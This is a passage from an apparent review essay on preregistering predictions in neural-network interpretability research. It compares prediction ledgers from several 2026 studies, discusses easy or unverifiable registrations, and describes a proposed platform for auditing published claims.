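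The interval establishes a reversal because it excludes zero. The verdict alone does not, since even a precisely measured increase of 10% would have falsified the main prediction under these rules. Richards slightly overstates the result by calling the reduction material, because the interval includes −0.223, the equivalent threshold for a reduction.

The reversal is easy to explain after the fact. Richards suggests that the directions a model drives strongly together may lie along smoother parts of its geometry. Had this explanation come first, researchers would have expected low holonomy to be a sign of meaning, and the same data would have confirmed it. Because the opposite prediction was already on record, readers can see that the explanation came later and still needs a test.

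Although the study was preregistered, its comparison of active and mixed planes was not a good test of meaning. The active planes used the strongest pair of features, while the mixed planes included a feature the model was not using, so the strength or number of active features could explain the difference. In a check after the main analysis, stretching and other distortion of the reference directions accounted for about 40% of the variation in the gap between active and mixed planes. Richards proposes controlling for these factors in a new experiment instead of reinterpreting this one.

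### Predict, intervene, validate

Bugaud (2026), in *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, proposes a procedure for testing claims about a whole class of networks. The researcher first derives a prediction from the supposed mechanism, registers it and tests it blind on new models. The researcher then intervenes on the mechanism, with controls, and finally checks whether the claim holds under different conditions without retuning.

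Bugaud's example concerns dimensions of an Elman network's internal state that don't vary with the input. Elman networks are an early design that reads a sequence one step at a time. On 300 new models, the blind prediction had an AUROC of 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen negative one, and guessing would give 0.5. At the cutoff Bugaud had registered, 97.8% of the positive predictions were correct, and they included 92.0% of the actual positives. Interventions on the mechanism had the expected effect in all 393 trials, and the claim held in all 160 tests at 12.5 times the original scale.

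Bugaud also reports that 13 of 15 candidate hypotheses failed their registered thresholds. Labelers seldom keep such a count, but it helps show how easily the two successes could have occurred by chance. If 15 wrong hypotheses each had a 5% chance of passing, at least two would pass 17% of the time. Two passes would therefore be weak evidence on their own, so the interventions and the tests at larger scale are needed.

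The routine suits small networks that researchers can train by the hundred. To study one feature in one large model, researchers would have to use new passages instead of new models.

### The prediction ledgers of 2026

Several other papers from 2026 include a ledger, a list of registered predictions with their outcomes. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (Agarwal, Tariq and Rajbhar, 2026) examines a mathematical mistake in which a language model writes one wrong plus or minus sign and then carries on correctly. The researchers used 1,000 cases to choose the layers, a "sign direction" in the activations and the thresholds for passing. They tested their predictions on 2,253 new cases, and 23 of 29 checks passed. In Llama 3.3 70B, subtracting the direction flipped 13 of 14 wrongly written minus signs in calculus problems. In Phi-4, the sign was just as easy to locate, but the same intervention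 flipped almost no signs.

In *Natural Ungrokking*, Li and Sreedhar (2026) trained small models that learned to continue "Sue cried because" with "she" and later lost the rule, although the training text still contained evidence for it. Of their 42 predictions, 22 passed, 12 failed and 8 could not count either way. In one experiment, the researchers edited the training text to weaken the rule, and it disappeared as predicted. But the edit also damaged unrelated abilities in two of three runs, so under their registered checks they did not count the result as a success. They had also named seven results that would refute a main hypothesis, and two occurred. In one of these, adding the evidence back did not restore the rule.

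Zhu (2026), in *Reading the Gate, Not the Interference*, examined what goes wrong when researchers merge separately fine-tuned versions of a model. Of the 14 original predictions, seven held, four failed and three were partly right. Zhu had also recorded a confidence for each prediction, ten of them as percentages. Those ten add up to 600%, so Zhu should have expected six of the ten predictions to hold. Five did and a sixth was partly right, so the percentages were roughly accurate overall.

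*Before the Choice* (2026) tested whether a probe could read a language model's upcoming choice from its activations. The preregistered plan required the probe to beat four comparison methods. The probe was right on both members of a pair in 2.0% of 293 pairs, compared with about 2.8% expected from guessing. It beat only one of the four methods, which got every pair wrong.

*LawKAN* (2026) is about network design instead of interpretability, but its ledger is the longest, with 130 entries.

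| Study | Predictions | Passed | Failed | Partly right | No verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *LawKAN* | 130 | 83 | 29 | 14 | 4 |
| Li and Sreedhar | 42 | 22 | 12 | 0 | 8 |
| Agarwal and colleagues | 29 | 23 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Bugaud | 15 | 2 | 13 | 0 | 0 |
| Zhu | 14 | 7 | 4 | 3 | 0 |
| *Before the Choice* | 4 | 1 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Richards | 3 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 1 |

The pass rates range from 0% to 79%, but a higher rate doesn't mean a better study. Bugaud was filtering candidates and expected most to fail, whereas Agarwal and colleagues had 1,000 cases to learn from before they set their pass marks. The reported failures are encouraging because they show that these researchers did not simply drop what went wrong. But others with embarrassing results may never have published them.

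Researchers can also be tempted to reinterpret a result when their prediction fails. *HiPACE* (2026) studied absorption, in which a narrow SAE feature takes over cases that a broader one should cover. Its preregistered plan required a correlation of −0.6 or lower, but the result was +0.41. The paper reports the failure plainly, then argues that the question remains open under a corrected measure. That may be true, but the corrected measure needs its own preregistered test.

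Some predictions remain undecided because the test was too small. *The price of knowing how a network computes* (2026) argues that a pilot study can show how much testing a claim about a mechanism will need, so researchers could register that amount along with the claim. The paper calculates that the share of claims left undecided is inversely proportional to the square root of the amount of testing, so halving that share takes four times as much testing.

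### Objections and replies

Preregistration still allows unplanned discoveries because it applies only to the test that follows an idea. Nanda thought of reversing the Othello colors while looking at a neuron's top examples, an idea he couldn't have planned, but its test could be preregistered. Leavitt and Morcos similarly wanted intuitions to become hypotheses that a result could refute. Agarwal and colleagues explored freely in their first batch of cases and were strict only with the second. Vaccaro would let researchers register a plan in stages, with rules such as using harder questions if accuracy in the pilot is above 90%. *Reproducibility* (2025) cites a survey in which researchers recommended preregistration overall but said it made projects longer and more stressful.

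Another objection to preregistration is that AI experiments are cheap to repeat. Horton and colleagues wrote in 2023 that when an experiment costs a dollar and takes 30 seconds, "it is hard to see what the benefit would be". Vaccaro replies that low cost makes preregistration more necessary, because a researcher can try hundreds of versions and report only the one that worked. Publishing the code doesn't solve this, because others can reproduce the reported version but can't see the rest. Horton and colleagues have a point when the model is public, because a sceptic can test a label on new text for very little money. But this protects readers only if someone runs the test, and Vaccaro doubts that busy reviewers will.

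Researchers can also register predictions that are bound to succeed. McCann (2026), in *Polymorphism Is Rotation*, set four pass criteria for an explanation of a small transformer. Three of them could not fail on the model that the explanation came from. One compared the model's weights with themselves, and the other two each compared a pair of mathematically equal quantities, which could differ only by rounding. The fourth measured how closely the model's outputs matched the algorithm it was supposed to follow, and the error was 1.74 times the limit. McCann acknowledges all this and treats the three easy passes as checks on the software. The same three tests could and did fail on separately trained copies of the model.

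Researchers can guard against easy predictions by writing down what the rival explanation predicts, as in the plan for legal text. Recording how confident they are in each prediction, as Zhu did, also shows readers which predictions were risky.

The date of a plan may be hard to prove. Many authors keep their plans in their own repositories and publish a hash, a short code that is computed from a file and changes if the file is altered. In *Message capacity and claim wording set the transition points of collective truth-finding* (2026), "pre-registered" means a local file with a timestamp and a hash, not an entry in an outside registry. *Written Instructions Versus Searched Prompts* (2026) gives the time of its freeze to the second, but the repository was not public. LawKAN's dated journal is available to editors and reviewers on request, and *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) withholds ten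 of its frozen files for now. A hash proves that a file hasn't changed since someone else received the hash, so a hash that first appears in the finished paper doesn't show whether the plan came before the data.

A public registry gives better proof. *When Chain-of-Thought Helps and When It Hurts* (2026), a study of step-by-step reasoning, was registered with the Open Science Framework on May 9, 2026, and discloses that the researchers had already seen one model's accuracy on two tests. In *Readable Is Not Steerable* (2026), a study of models of fluid flow, a program kept the test data sealed unless the plan was on file and unchanged. Since the researchers controlled the program, this protects better against carelessness than against fraud.

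A public registration date doesn't show what researchers did before it. They could try fifty prompts in private, register the one that worked and then "predict" its result. Vaccaro's template therefore includes a question about how many prompts and models they tried beforehand. Researchers could still lie, but they would have to make a specific false statement that others might later expose.

The last objection has no complete answer, because registration can't remove an assumption that everyone shares. Suppose the first Othello team had registered the prediction that a nonlinear probe would read black and white discs much better than a linear one. The prediction would have held, but the conclusion that the network had no simple code for the board would still have been wrong. Both sides in the group-multiplication dispute could have registered tests that a rival algorithm would also pass.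 Registration can at least make an assumption easier to see. Richards had to write down that "active" features would stand in for meaningful ones, which gave readers a specific assumption to dispute.

### Continuous review after publication

Outsiders are more likely to notice a shared assumption, but most of them see a study only after it is finished. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Michael Lan and colleagues propose an online platform where anyone could add to the record of a published study at any time. It would collect replications, negative results, partial results and criticisms, which are now scattered across forum posts, chat servers and private messages.

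Users could also propose guidelines, such as always running a particular test on a circuit, and debate them with links to evidence. Auditors could then turn those the evidence supports into standard protocols. The paper's examples include trying a method on random networks, reporting results for random samples as well as favorable cases, and checking whether a feature stays inactive on text that its label covers. Biologists set a precedent in 2001 with a standard for reporting microarray experiments, which measure the activity of many genes at once.

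The third part of the proposal would track what each claim depends on. If a label depends on a corpus being representative, and someone shows that it isn't, the system would lower its estimate of the label's reliability and alert people who follow the claim. AI agents could trace these chains of reasoning, with people checking their work. Auditors could also check whether the researchers stated their hypotheses before seeing the data.

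Lan and colleagues answer the likely objection that practical success is proof enough by arguing that someone still has to define success, for instance what it means to steer a model "well". They also anticipate the worry that standards would stifle new ideas, and reply that the guidelines should be minimal and open to revision.

The proposal acknowledges that its platform has no users yet. The platform would also depend on unpaid work that earns little credit, though a public portfolio for reviewers is meant to change that. The proposal doesn't address the problem of familiarity. Most reviewers will already have read the published label, so their comments would be more informative if some of them first labeled a few features without seeing the published labels.

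### Adoption and missing comparisons

Preregistration remains voluntary in AI research. *Reproducibility* reported in 2025 that research venues did not require it, and Vaccaro, writing for a major machine learning conference in 2026, was still urging venues to ask authors whether they had registered their studies. *Pre-registered tests of solid-state-physics-inspired LLM compression* (2026) describes a short template from 2023 that fixes a predictive model's research question, data, measures and baselines before anyone touches the test set. The papers in the table and Chen's tests of automated scores show that some interpretability researchers now register predictions, but nobody appears to have counted how many.

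No published study appears to compare registered with unregistered interpretability work. Vaccaro notes that preregistered studies in the behavioral sciences tend to report smaller effects and more null results. This could reflect registration limiting flexible analysis, but researchers who choose to register may also be more careful or work on riskier questions.

A fair comparison of preregistered and ordinary interpretability work would randomly assign half the teams to register a label, a competing label and a passing score for each feature before testing it, while the other half worked as usual. Independent scorers would then test all the labels on text that neither group had seen. Existing studies cannot separate the effect of registration from that of familiarity, because none varied what the researchers knew about the data. The experiment could separate the two by giving half the teams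 in each group a description of the training corpus. If registration mainly prevents mistakes caused by expecting a certain answer, it should improve labels most for the teams that received the description.
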